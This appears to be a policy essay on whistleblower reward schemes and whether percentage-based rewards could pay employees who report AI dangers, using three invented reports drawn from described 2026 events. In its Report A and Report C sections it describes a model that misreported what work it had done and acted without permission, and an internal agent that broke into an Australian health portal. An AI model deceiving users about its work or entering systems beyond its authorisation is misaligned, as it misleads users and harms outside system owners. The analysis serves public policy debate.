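# Rewarding reports of harm when no money has been lost

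## What reward schemes do, and three AI reports with no sum attached

A whistleblower reward scheme is a standing offer of money for information about wrongdoing or danger. Governments run the best-known schemes, but companies and charities can run them too. The whistleblower is usually an insider, such as an employee or a contractor, who takes the information to someone able to act on it. Companies also pay bounties to outside testers who find flaws in their products, but this is a separate practice with its own rules.

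Most schemes tie the payment to money that a government collects, either a recovery, which compensates for a loss, or a penalty, which punishes an offender whether or not anyone lost anything. The authority can use either as the reward base, the sum from which it calculates the award. A scheme also needs a trigger, the event that makes the award payable (often the collection itself), and many have a threshold, a minimum recovery or penalty below which they pay nothing. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the financial markets, pays whistleblowers a percentage of the penalties it collects. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep a share of the proceeds.

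All of this depends on a sum of money from which a percentage can be paid. An employee of an AI company may know that a model failed a safety test, or that it can do something dangerous that the company has kept quiet about. If nobody has lost money, a percentage scheme pays that employee nothing, however useful the report.

Governments pay for information because employees often see wrongdoing well before officials do, and because speaking up can end their careers. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, point out that even in securities trading, a closely regulated field, the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers, or about $5 million each on average. They expect insiders to be a key source of information about AI too. The people who built a model may be the only ones able to identify its risks, and at the time of writing American law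 mostly did not require safety tests before release, outside audits or incident reports. The SEC total is decent evidence that the agency found the information useful, but it doesn't show how many of those people would have come forward without a reward.

Percentage schemes also appeal to governments because the offender in effect funds the award. When there is no sum to take a percentage of, the government has to decide how much the report is worth and find the money to pay for it.

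### Reward, protection and compensation

People who argue about whistleblowing often confuse three remedies. One is protection, a rule that forbids employers to punish someone for a report. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors of AI companies from retaliation but would not pay them a reward, as Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains. Grassley tried to pass it quickly in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November.

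Compensation is money for the harm a person suffered because they made a report. In Britain an employment tribunal can make an uncapped award for a lost job, a damaged career or injury to feelings, and the employer who did the damage pays it. In *Whistleblowing*, an article for the British advice charity Protect, Sit stresses that these awards depend on the provable harm to the person, regardless of the scale of the wrongdoing. A reward instead depends on the importance of the report or the money it brought in, and may bear little relation to what happened to the reporter.

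Suppose one accountant exposes a large fraud and keeps her job, and another exposes a small one and loses his. She might receive a very large reward but no compensation, while he might receive substantial compensation but no reward if the fraud fell below the threshold. Neither payment substitutes for the other, and Protect accepts rewards only as an addition to full compensation.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) supports the pending bills but objects that they help only after someone has spoken. A researcher who is still deciding whether to speak has to weigh the risk of a lawsuit, even one she would eventually win. A sweeping confidentiality agreement can deter her even if no court would enforce it, because she may not know it is unenforceable. The paper proposes outlawing such agreements. A cash reward would also act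 before she decides, by giving her an incentive to speak, and this is the main reason to consider one.

### Four things a report may concern

Existing reward schemes best fit reports of a loss where investigators can estimate how much money is missing. For example, a contractor has overbilled a ministry, or a taxpayer has hidden income.

Other reports concern an offence without a loss. Under SEC Rule 21F-17, a company commits a violation by imposing an agreement that would stop people from reporting to the agency, even if it never silences anyone. Sayidali and colleagues mention a case under this rule in fiscal year 2024 that ended in an $18 million penalty. Such a penalty can be imposed even if no investor lost money, and a reward scheme can then pay out a share of it.

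When a danger breaks no rule, there is no recovered money or penalty on which to base a reward. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They complained that ordinary whistleblower law covers illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were still legal. Setting a reward is also hard outside AI, even where someone has plainly done wrong. Sit asks how much a carer deserves for saving an elderly person from abuse, in a sector where fines are not the usual remedy.

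Another kind of report concerns findings that an organisation has concealed or misstated. Bullock and Arnold imagine a developer whose routine safety evaluation reveals that a new model, with some coaxing, will plan and execute devastating cyberattacks. The developer adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get round, releases the model and misrepresents the test results in public. The two lawyers think it "highly uncertain" whether this would be illegal, although they allow that a prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster.

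These categories overlap, and a legislature can move a report from one to another. If a law requires a developer to disclose a finding and the developer does not, an employee's document recording that finding becomes evidence of an offence. Such proposals were circulating in Washington at the start of December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewrite of a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would expand safety incident reporting, and a business leaders' group that wants such reporting to be mandatory.

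Three fictional reports illustrate the difficulty. In each, an invented employee exposes an invented developer. All three are based on real events in 2026 at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, but OpenAI's actions in those events differed somewhat from the invented developer's.

### Report A: a failed evaluation

In Report A, the employee reveals that the developer released a model after it failed an internal safety test. A failed evaluation is a test result that falls short of a limit set by the developer or by law, and here the developer set the limit.

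The real model is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story, reports that it fell short in alignment tests, which assess whether a system follows human intent. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had or had not done. It also continued tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite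 Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), so the release is invented, although the failed tests are real.

The people at risk in Report A are the model's users, who may act on a false account of finished work, and outsiders whose systems the model accesses without permission. There may be no identifiable victim when the report is made.

There is also little money to recover, because failing one's own test is not in itself an offence. The developer might face a penalty if it had told investors that the model passed. Legal 500 notes that the SEC has already settled charges against two investment advisers over their claims to use AI. The False Claims Act might apply if a government agency had bought the model because of the same assurance. Both routes base the penalty on the false statement, so a trivial test failure behind a large contract could bring a bigger award than a grave one behind a free product,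 which the designer of a safety scheme is unlikely to want.

### Report B: an undisclosed capability

The employee reveals that a model crossed the developer's own cyber-risk threshold and that the developer told no one outside the organization. An undisclosed capability is something a model can do that its developer knows about but has not reported, even though a report was due or expected.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has a level called Critical for cybersecurity. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

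- it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help;
- it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against such targets, from start to finish, when given only a broad goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. On 1 September, it designated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026). Part of the evidence came from expert-led tests in which Astra built a chain of exploits against a hardened browser. When the browser opened a file, the chain escaped the sandbox meant to confine it and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI published all this itself, and said it issued the August notice to be transparent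 with the public and the security community. Report B is therefore based on a capability that has a real counterpart, but the silence it describes is invented.

Report B may involve no failure, since even an unreleased model can cross the level while every safeguard holds. But the danger begins before release. OpenAI names two routes to severe harm, misuse by malicious people and unauthorised action by the model itself, and notes that the second also applies to development inside the company. The operators and users of the systems that such a model could attack are exposed, and they lose time to prepare if nobody tells them.

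Of the three reports, Report B offers the least money to collect. It involves no customer with a claim and no damaged system, and the developer set the level itself and can change it. Only a legal duty to disclose would make a penalty possible. Without such a duty, it is even unclear what counts as "undisclosed". Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports OpenAI's acknowledgement that the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour by AI during training, evaluation and deployment. The statement followed a separate episode that OpenAI called the "wiki incident" and discussed publicly only after Reuters had published a story.

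### Report C: an undisclosed incident

The employee reveals that one of the developer's AI agents, a program that carries out computer tasks by itself, entered an outside system without permission, and that the developer has not told the system's owner.

Of the three reports, this one stays closest to the record. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent running without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of past agent runs. On 10 September, 29 days later,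 the company emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message the following afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform his government, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). OpenAI did notify the owner, but late and outside the usual channel. Report C is a hypothetical in which an employee came forward during those 29 days, before OpenAI had sent any notice. The published timeline contains no sign that anyone did.

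The direct victim is the agency. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the portal held only aggregated statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The closest thing to a loss is the cost of the investigation, the repairs and the task force that followed.

Report C is also the most likely of the three to lead to a penalty, because unauthorised entry into a computer system is already a crime in many countries. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told reporters that policymakers should consider enforcing such laws before writing new ones. It is less certain how well these laws fit the case, because such offences often depend on intent, and OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". Jurisdiction is also a problem, because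 any fine might go to Australia, while the employee would probably work in the United States and seek a reward from an American agency.

### What the reporter stands to lose

The personal risks are similar in all three cases and, unlike the harm, are easy to express in dollars. AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in equity, which employees of a private company can often sell only when the company arranges a sale. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, so he did not lose it. Sayidali and colleagues also describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and accused her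 of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, and neither can other employees who are considering a report.

Legal protection differs among the three reports, however. Report C describes a probable crime, and most state whistleblower laws protect reports of legal violations. Reports A and B may describe only a danger, which many of those laws don't cover. Report B adds another risk because the proof may consist of working attack methods or trade secrets. An employee who hands over too much, or gives it to the wrong person, gives the developer a credible reason to sue. An employee with Report C is more likely to face the problem of being identified. If only a security team and a few managers know about an incident, the company has few people to suspect, even if the report is anonymous.

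## How percentage schemes calculate a reward in different countries

An employee who accepts those risks in the hope of a percentage reward depends on a series of decisions by other people, and several of those decisions can reduce the reward to zero. Lockhart (2024) sets out the usual sequence in *The Inside Track*, a study of economic crime that draws on 39 interviews with officials, lawyers, academics, whistleblowers and others in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia. It would be much the same for any scheme that pays whistleblowers out of the money an agency collects.

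### From tip to payment

The whistleblower first sends the agency a tip, either directly or through a lawyer. Under the American and Canadian schemes, a lawyer can pass on the information without naming the client. The lawyer usually works for a share of the reward, so has a reason to check and organise the evidence before sending it. Presumably the lawyer also has a reason to turn away a client whose report is unlikely to produce any money, however serious the danger. An employee with Report B could be turned away for this reason before any official had seen the evidence.

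To qualify for a reward under most schemes, a whistleblower must come forward voluntarily, which means before the agency demands the information and without an existing legal duty to report it to the authorities. If a legislature required individual AI safety researchers to report dangerous findings to the government, it might therefore disqualify them from a reward. A duty that fell only on the company would be less likely to have this effect.

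The information must also be original, meaning that the agency doesn't already have it and that it comes from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis. Analysis based only on public data can qualify if it reveals something that isn't generally known. Schemes commonly exclude legally privileged material, information the whistleblower committed a crime to get, and much of what compliance staff learn in their jobs. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates markets in futures and similar contracts, also require whistleblowers or their lawyers to submit the information under penalty of perjury.

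A specialist office inside the agency reads each tip and passes promising ones to investigators, who may open a new case or add the tip to an existing one. If investigators can corroborate the tip, the agency decides whether to bring an enforcement action. The whistleblower can help with the case but cannot force the agency to pursue it. An agency might drop a sound case because it is short of staff or doubts it would win in court, and the whistleblower would then get nothing for an accurate report.

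Even a successful action usually has to reach a minimum amount before the whistleblower can get a reward. Lockhart gives this threshold as at least 1 million in local currency for the North American schemes and explains that it steers whistleblowers towards significant violations. She describes it as a minimum amount of money recovered, whereas GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report from the US Congress's audit agency, refers to SEC enforcement actions with more than $1 million in monetary sanctions. GAO's wording is closer to that of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that created the SEC and CFTC schemes. The difference would matter if the SEC fined a company $5 million but collected only $800,000. On GAO's reading, the case would still meet the threshold, but the whistleblower would get a percentage of the $800,000.

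American agencies post a notice of each qualifying action on their websites, and anyone who believes they contributed has 90 days to apply for a reward. The agency doesn't have to look for them, whereas the Ontario Securities Commission, which handles far fewer cases, contacts the whistleblower itself.

The agency then chooses a percentage of the money it has collected, between 10 and 30 percent for the SEC and the CFTC. The percentage rises if the whistleblower gave early, specific and useful information, kept helping with the case, used the company's internal reporting system or suffered unusual personal hardship. It falls if they delayed unreasonably, gave incomplete information or interfered with the investigation. The agency also considers any part the whistleblower played in the wrongdoing, and a conviction for it rules out a reward.

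In 2020 the SEC made smaller awards more predictable by presuming that a whistleblower should get the full 30 percent if the reward would be $5 million or less and none of the negative factors applies. Academics whom Lockhart cites estimate that around 75 percent of rewards under the American schemes have been $5 million or less, so this presumption matters more to the typical whistleblower than very large awards, such as the record $279 million that the SEC awarded to one person in 2023. A whistleblower can appeal if the agency refuses to pay, but cannot contest the percentage it awards.

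### A share of the recovery or a share of the penalty

The longest-running American scheme, the False Claims Act, shares out money that the government recovers from people who defrauded it. The Act dates from 1863, when Abraham Lincoln's administration wanted help against dishonest military suppliers during the Civil War, and Congress gave it its modern form in 1986. A whistleblower who sues under it receives 15 to 30 percent of the proceeds. According to figures that Lockhart cites, these suits recovered more than $50 billion between 1986 and 2022, of which whistleblowers received more than $7 billion.

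The proceeds can include penalties as well as repayment, but the case must concern the government's own money. This limit was one reason the Justice Department created another scheme in 2024. Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said in *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks* that whistleblowers can bring such suits "only for fraud against the government".

Tax rewards work in a similar way. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, pays 15 to 30 percent of what it collects because of the information. Bradley Birkenfeld, a private banker, received $104 million for exposing how the Swiss bank UBS had helped Americans evade tax, even though he had served two and a half years in prison for his own part in it. Tax rewards are little use against an AI developer that hides a failed safety test but pays its taxes in full.

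The SEC and the CFTC calculate rewards as a percentage of sanctions, which include penalties and profits that an offender has to give up. So if a whistleblower had prompted the $18 million case under Rule 21F-17 and the company had paid in full, the reward would have been between $1.8 million and $5.4 million, whether or not any investor had lost money.

*Whistleblowers Welcomed*, an article on Mondaq, a website that carries law firms' commentary, reports that the SEC scheme has led to more than $6.3 billion in sanctions collected since 2011 and more than $2.2 billion in rewards. These totals imply an average reward of about 35 percent, which is above the legal maximum, so they cannot cover the same cases. The SEC can also reward people for related cases that other authorities bring, which probably explains the difference.

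A reward can be only loosely connected to a loss, as in a scheme at the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which prosecutes price-fixing and rigged bids. Mondaq's *An Unusual Partnership* explains that the Division has no power of its own to pay whistleblowers. In July 2025 it therefore partnered with the US Postal Service, which can collect fines and reward people who report offences that affect it. The reward is 15 to 30 percent of a criminal fine or recovery of at least $1 million. If several people qualify, they share no more than 30 percent.

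The first payment was made on 29 January 2026, to a whistleblower who received $1 million for reporting rigged online auctions of used cars. National Law Review's *DOJ’s Antitrust Division Makes First-Ever Whistleblower Award* (2026) identifies the company as EBLOCK, which had bought another auction business in November 2020 and failed to act immediately to stop the crimes under way there. The conspirators shared confidential bids and wrote software that placed fake ones in the names of real dealerships. EBLOCK agreed to a $3.28 million fine in a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends a case while the company meets prosecutors' conditions. The award seems to be the maximum 30% of that fine, $984,000, rounded up.

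Car buyers had paid too much, but Mondaq's *DOJ Antitrust Division Announces First-Ever Whistleblower Reward* points out that nobody alleged direct harm to the Postal Service. The reward came out of the fine and didn't depend on either the buyers or the Postal Service recovering money. This is a single case, and prosecutors had an obvious interest in reading the postal requirement broadly, but it suggests that a determined agency can use another agency's power to pay rewards when Congress hasn't given it that power.

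A percentage scheme can therefore pay a reward when no money has been lost, but only if the government receives a penalty or some other payment. Reports A and B are difficult because they involve no such payment.

A whistleblower also gets no share of a penalty if the agency that collects it has no reward scheme. GAO examined four American agencies and found that the SEC and the IRS pay rewards, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) reported no such payments. The FTC takes tips about fraud, scams and anticompetitive conduct. OSHA deals with workplace dangers and enforces the whistleblower provisions of more than 20 laws, and its findings have led to reinstatement and back pay. So an employee might tell the FTC that a developer had deceived its customers about a safety test, help bring about a large penalty and receive none of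 it.

Senior officials in North American reward programmes told Lockhart that they would welcome the power to make discretionary awards, including for information that had proved valuable to an investigation but had not led to any recovery. They said this even though they deal with financial crime, where there is usually far more money to collect than in a case about a dangerous AI model. South Korea already has a similar power.

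### How other countries set the terms

Private lawsuits on the government's behalf began in medieval England, but Parliament abolished them in 1951, after they had gained a reputation for encouraging extortion through secret settlements. Britain now relies on payments that officials control. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, has had a discretionary power to reward informants since 2005. It paid out £509,000 in the 2022/23 financial year, less than the one whistleblower in the EBLOCK case received. HMRC launched a further scheme in late 2025, which is not covered here. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) offers up to £250,000 for inside information about a cartel, a group of companies that secretly agree not to compete.

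Canada has been more willing to copy the American model. Its federal tax agency introduced rewards in 2014 for reports of major international tax evasion and aggressive tax avoidance. Canada has no national securities regulator, so each province decided for itself whether to offer rewards in that field. Quebec and Alberta rejected them, while Ontario, home of the country's largest stock exchange, began a scheme in 2016. The province's securities commission adapted the SEC's rules but set lower percentages and a cap.

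The table below compares the American securities and commodities schemes with the Canadian and British ones for which Lockhart gives terms.

| Scheme | Reward base | Percentage | Threshold | Cap | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC and CFTC, United States | Sanctions collected | 10 to 30 | More than $1 million | None | Agency chooses within the range; whistleblower can appeal a refusal but not the percentage |
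| Ontario Securities Commission, Canada | Money recovered | 5 to 15 | CA$1 million | CA$5 million | Commission chooses within the range; no appeal |
| CMA, United Kingdom | No percentage base | None | None | £250,000 | Authority sets the amount |
| HMRC, United Kingdom (2005 power) | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Officials decide whether to pay and how much |

Ontario's cap affects only large cases. A whistleblower on the top rate of 15 percent reaches it when the commission recovers about CA$33 million, and one on the bottom rate of 5 percent reaches it at CA$100 million. Above those amounts, a larger penalty for a graver offence does not increase the reward. An uncapped American reward keeps growing, which gives people a reason to report the largest cases but can also produce payments that the public finds hard to accept.

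A legislature could in principle use the British model for AI dangers that can't be measured in money, because an authority that can set a reward anywhere up to £250,000 doesn't need to calculate a percentage. But potential whistleblowers have little idea how much to expect. HMRC doesn't report its rewards in its annual accounts, and the CMA publishes no statistics on what it has paid. Lockhart notes that a published range also helps whistleblowers to reach a fee agreement with a lawyer, which would be harder when the reward is unpredictable.

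A country with lower fines cannot expect the American percentages to produce similar results. Lockhart warns that Britain and Australia impose much lower penalties for corporate wrongdoing than the United States does, and that they might have to raise their fines before a percentage scheme could work. The same problem could arise under a new AI law that fined developers at most $900,000 for concealing a dangerous capability. A scheme with a $1 million threshold would never pay for a report of a single offence, even if the developer paid the full fine. Without the threshold, the top American rate would yield $270,000, well short of the nearly $2 million in equity that Kokotajlo risked.

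Some governments have avoided rewards for reasons that have little to do with how to calculate them. In Australia, parliamentary inquiries in 1989, 1994 and 2009 rejected rewards on ethical and cultural grounds. A fourth inquiry recommended a scheme in 2017, but the political will to create one then stalled. In Britain, the two main financial regulators strongly opposed rewards in 2014, partly because they doubted that payments would bring in more or better information.

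The European Union's whistleblower directive offers protection but no reward. According to Lockhart, the European Commission adopted the underlying package in April 2018 without considering financial incentives. The directive is therefore weak evidence that Europe considered rewards and rejected them.

### American schemes since 2024

When Lisa Monaco announced the Justice Department's new scheme in August 2024, she described the existing ones as a patchwork. The SEC, the CFTC and the IRS each covered misconduct within their own jurisdictions, and many corporate crimes fell outside all three. The department's Criminal Division therefore began to offer rewards for information about corporate crime in several areas. It added more areas in May 2025, including sanctions offences, customs fraud and corporate breaches of immigration law.

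This pilot is unusual because it pays rewards only from forfeiture, the process by which the government takes property connected with a crime, such as the money from a fraud. Under Department of Justice guidance, the net proceeds must exceed $1 million. Matthew Krueger, a lawyer at Foley & Lardner, wrote in *DOJ Offers Rewards* (2024) that fines and penalties don't count, and he called the scheme "relatively narrow in its applicability". If prosecutors seized no assets, a whistleblower could receive nothing even though the company paid a large criminal fine.

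The 2024 terms also pay less on the largest cases. ABA Journal's *DOJ launches corporate whistleblower awards program* reports that a whistleblower could get up to 30 percent of the first $100 million and 5 percent of anything above that. On a forfeiture of $300 million, that is at most $40 million, compared with $90 million under the SEC's maximum of 30 percent of the whole amount. The department also guarantees no minimum, because it pays at its sole discretion. It refuses to pay anyone who "meaningfully participated" in the crime. This rule is stricter than the SEC's and would have excluded Birkenfeld.

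By October 2026 the pilot was more than two years old, yet the Department of Justice's *Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program* page still listed the award claim forms as "available soon". This offers little reassurance to someone deciding whether to risk a career, although it doesn't prove that nobody has received a reward. The page lists eight areas of crime, which don't include unauthorised access to a computer system. An employee with Report C would therefore probably be ineligible, even if prosecutors charged the developer and seized some of its assets.

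The Treasury's scheme is more promising as a model. Congress created it in 2021 to reward reports of money laundering and sanctions evasion, and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, runs it. On 30 March 2026, FinCEN proposed a rule to implement it. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, the rule would offer whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money recovered in cases with more than $1 million in penalties and let them report anonymously.

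American banks must report suspicious activity and maintain an effective compliance programme. The FinCEN scheme is useful here because it covers failures to do either. A bank can break these rules even if nobody shows that a criminal used it to launder money. A whistleblower can therefore report a missing safeguard, much as an employee of an AI developer might report that the company had no working procedure to stop the release of a model that failed its tests.

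Of the percentage schemes, this one seems to me the closest match to the problem of AI risk, because the offence comes before the harm. But it works only because Congress first required banks to have the safeguard and set penalties for not having it. A similar law for AI developers would have to define an adequate safety programme, which is harder than defining a suspicious bank transfer, and set fines large enough to meet the threshold.

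On 1 October 2026, Colin McDonald, who heads the Justice Department's new National Fraud Enforcement Division, issued Directive 26-12, which told his staff to design better incentives for whistleblowers. On 20 October, the department announced the Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program in *Justice Department Announces Innovative Whistleblower Rewards Program to Combat Fraud* (2026). The programme pays $10,000 to $30,000, rather than a percentage, for information that leads to criminal charges, even if the case doesn't end in a large fine or forfeiture.

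Whistleblowers can be paid once prosecutors have filed and unsealed the charges, without waiting for a conviction or the end of the appeals, according to National Law Review's *The Whistleblower Windfall?*. The Treasury has committed $25 million to the programme, which has an initial term of three years. That would cover about 830 payments at the top rate or 2,500 at the bottom one if it all went on rewards. A whistleblower can accept the early payment and still seek a percentage from another scheme later.

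This is an advance for rewards without a recovery, because the government has set aside the money beforehand and no longer needs to collect it from the offender. However, the programme covers only health care fraud and fraud on certain federal programmes, and it still requires a criminal charge. The amounts might persuade a care worker who has seen false invoices, but they are small for a well-paid professional, and $30,000 would do little to persuade an AI researcher with a lot of equity at stake.

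Congress is still considering new percentage-style rewards in other fields. On 20 November 2026, two House Democrats, Sean Casten and Ted Lieu, introduced the Policing Insider Trading in Prediction Markets Act. Prediction markets let people bet on events such as elections or military strikes, and officials with secret information can cheat the other bettors. According to The Block's *Rep. Casten seeks to curb prediction market insider trading* (2026), the Justice Department would take anonymous reports and could pay the people who made them after a successful enforcement action.

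The CFTC already rewards tips in this area, but according to The News International's *House Democrats propose crackdown on alleged fraud*, the proposed scheme would focus more directly on crimes. In one of the cases behind the concern, a US soldier allegedly used confidential information to bet on the capture of Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. Other bettors lose money in such cases, but the danger to a military operation may be far more serious, and a reward based on the proceeds of the bet would not reflect that danger.

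### One penalty under three schemes

Suppose a company receives a $20 million penalty, pays $12 million and then runs out of money. The whistleblower supplied original information, cooperated fully and had no part in the offence. Assume that each scheme covers this kind of case.

Under the SEC's rules, the reward would be 10 to 30 percent of the $12 million that the agency collected, or $1.2 million to $3.6 million. Since the maximum is below $5 million and nothing counts against the whistleblower, the SEC would presume that the maximum is the right award. The unpaid $8 million reduces the reward by up to $2.4 million, although the whistleblower has no control over the company's finances.

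Because of the presumption, the whistleblower could in principle receive less if the company pays in full than if it pays only part. Thirty percent of $20 million is $6 million, which is too large for the presumption to apply, so the SEC could choose any figure from $2 million to $6 million.

In Ontario, with the same figures in Canadian dollars, the reward would be 5 to 15 percent of CA$12 million, or between CA$600,000 and CA$1.8 million, which is below the CA$5 million cap. The whistleblower would have no right to contest the amount the commission chose, even if it was the lowest possible.

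The Justice Department's pilot would pay nothing for a penalty, because it bases rewards on forfeited money. If prosecutors had instead obtained $12 million in net forfeited proceeds, the whistleblower could have received up to $3.6 million, at the department's discretion. The offence, the evidence and the amount of money could be the same in both cases, and the whistleblower would have no say in whether prosecutors sought a penalty or a forfeiture.

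## Decide which reports can earn a reward

The percentage schemes all reward reports of an offence, and the designer of a scheme for AI danger has to decide whether to require one too. The scheme could instead reward reports of a breach of the developer's own published safety policy, a substantial and specific danger, or anything on a list that officials wrote in advance. This decision comes before setting the size of the reward, because even a generous reward is no use to an employee whose report doesn't qualify.

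### Why rewards have mostly stayed in fraud

American scholars have proposed rewards for reports about workplace safety, pollution, civil rights and much else. But when Engstrom (2014) surveyed American regulation in *Whither Whistleblowing?*, he found reward schemes almost entirely in procurement, securities and tax fraud. Rewards have since been extended to price-fixing and vehicle safety, but fraud still dominates. Engstrom suggests that two features of a field determine how well rewards will work there.

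One factor is how direct the harm is, which in his sense means whether it falls on a fairly small number of identifiable people. A missing guardrail endangers the workers on one site, while tax fraud costs every taxpayer a little. Employees often report direct harms without payment, because they are in danger themselves or feel a moral duty to speak. A reward may then pay for reports that the government would have received anyway, and a small one may even put off people who would have acted from conscience. A false tax return provokes much less outrage, so there are few such people to put off, and the government may need large rewards to get anyone to talk.

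The other is how determinate the law is, meaning how specific its rules are and how closely they are confined to one subject. Tax law does fairly well on both counts. Where the law is vague, a whistleblower can't tell whether a report will lead to a penalty, and the government may have to offer more money to get the same number of reports. Vagueness is more dangerous if whistleblowers can bring lawsuits themselves, because lawyers who work for a share of the proceeds have a reason to stretch the law into areas the legislature never chose. An agency that only pays for information still decides which cases go ahead.

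This works better as advice than as an explanation of why fraud dominates reward programs. Engstrom himself describes the False Claims Act as open-ended, yet rewards have flourished under it. A simpler explanation is that fraud cases produce a lot of money to share.

Workplace safety is his main test outside fraud, and he concludes that rewards may work worse there than in the other fields where reformers propose them. Insiders' tips could help, because OSHA has so few inspectors that, by one older estimate he cites, a firm had about a one in 200 chance of an inspection in any year. OSHA also tended to target steady flows of violations over rare catastrophes and slow-acting hazards, where tips would help most. But the harm is direct, much of the law on new hazards is vague, and the maximum fine was $70,000 per violation when he wrote, so even a 30 percent share would be only $21,000. He also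 concludes that stronger protection against retaliation would probably bring in more reports. He admits that the evidence that payment weakens moral motives comes from experiments and may not carry over to dangerous workplaces.

AI dangers don't fit Engstrom's two tests neatly. Report C, the undisclosed intrusion, has one identifiable victim and the clearest law. Reports A and B have scattered or unknown victims and very little law. So the directness test favours rewards for A and B, while the determinacy test favours a reward for C. A large cyberattack would also resemble fraud in having many victims and a workplace accident in causing physical harm. Engstrom allows that people's outrage may depend on whether a harm is physical rather than on how widely it spreads.

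Thirteen people signed the "right to warn" letter without any reward, which is some evidence that conscience matters in AI companies too. But they were a small fraction of the staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and nobody knows how many of their colleagues had similar worries and kept quiet.

### A breach of law

Existing schemes mostly use this definition. An agency investigates the report, and a court makes the final decision if the company contests the case. Employees can check the law, or have a lawyer check it, before reporting, so the outcome is fairly predictable where the rules are specific.

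A rule that rewards only reports of offences misses every danger that the law doesn't yet address. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, the music-sharing service founded in 1999, whose legality was unclear at first. By the time the courts had resolved the question, other sites with slightly different technology had appeared. These sites won in the lower courts until the Supreme Court reversed the rulings in 2005. Six years is a very long time in AI development, and an employee who had to wait that long to learn whether a report concerned an offence would probably not count on a reward.

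### A breach of the developer's published safety policy

AI companies often promise more than the law requires, and a scheme could pay for proof that a company broke its promise. For example, an employee could compare OpenAI's Preparedness Framework with what the company did.

However, if no law backs the policy, the company decides what it means. A regulator could interpret it instead, but the company would still write the policy and could change it, perhaps shortly before a release. This definition would also expose careful companies to more reports than careless ones, because a company that promised nothing could not break a promise. A legislature could fix this by setting minimum contents for the policy, but those requirements would more or less amount to a safety law.

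### A substantial and specific danger

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from whistleblower protection laws, and it covers dangers whether or not anyone has broken a rule. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act uses it to protect civil servants who report such dangers. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, notes that Illinois protects private employees who report such a danger in good faith.

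The wording is less new than it sounds. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, count three decades of case law on it. But those cases mostly help to decide whether an employee deserved protection, which depends on whether she reasonably believed there was a danger. Before paying her public money, an agency would also want to know whether the danger was real and how serious it was. An employee who makes an honest mistake should keep her job, but the case for rewarding her is weaker. Even with a good lawyer, an employee would therefore have trouble predicting whether her report would earn a reward.

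A legislature might accept that uncertainty because a broad standard can cover a new hazard even when political opposition blocks a specific rule. American workplace law, for example, has a catch-all "general duty" clause that requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA used this clause against ergonomic injuries, such as those from repetitive work, before it issued detailed rules. Congress overturned the rules in 2001 after industry objected, and OSHA went back to using the clause.

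However, Bullock and Arnold expect that the danger standard would probably not cover fears of highly speculative future harms. An employee who thinks a model might one day escape its developer's control, but can't point to a test or an incident, would be unlikely to qualify.

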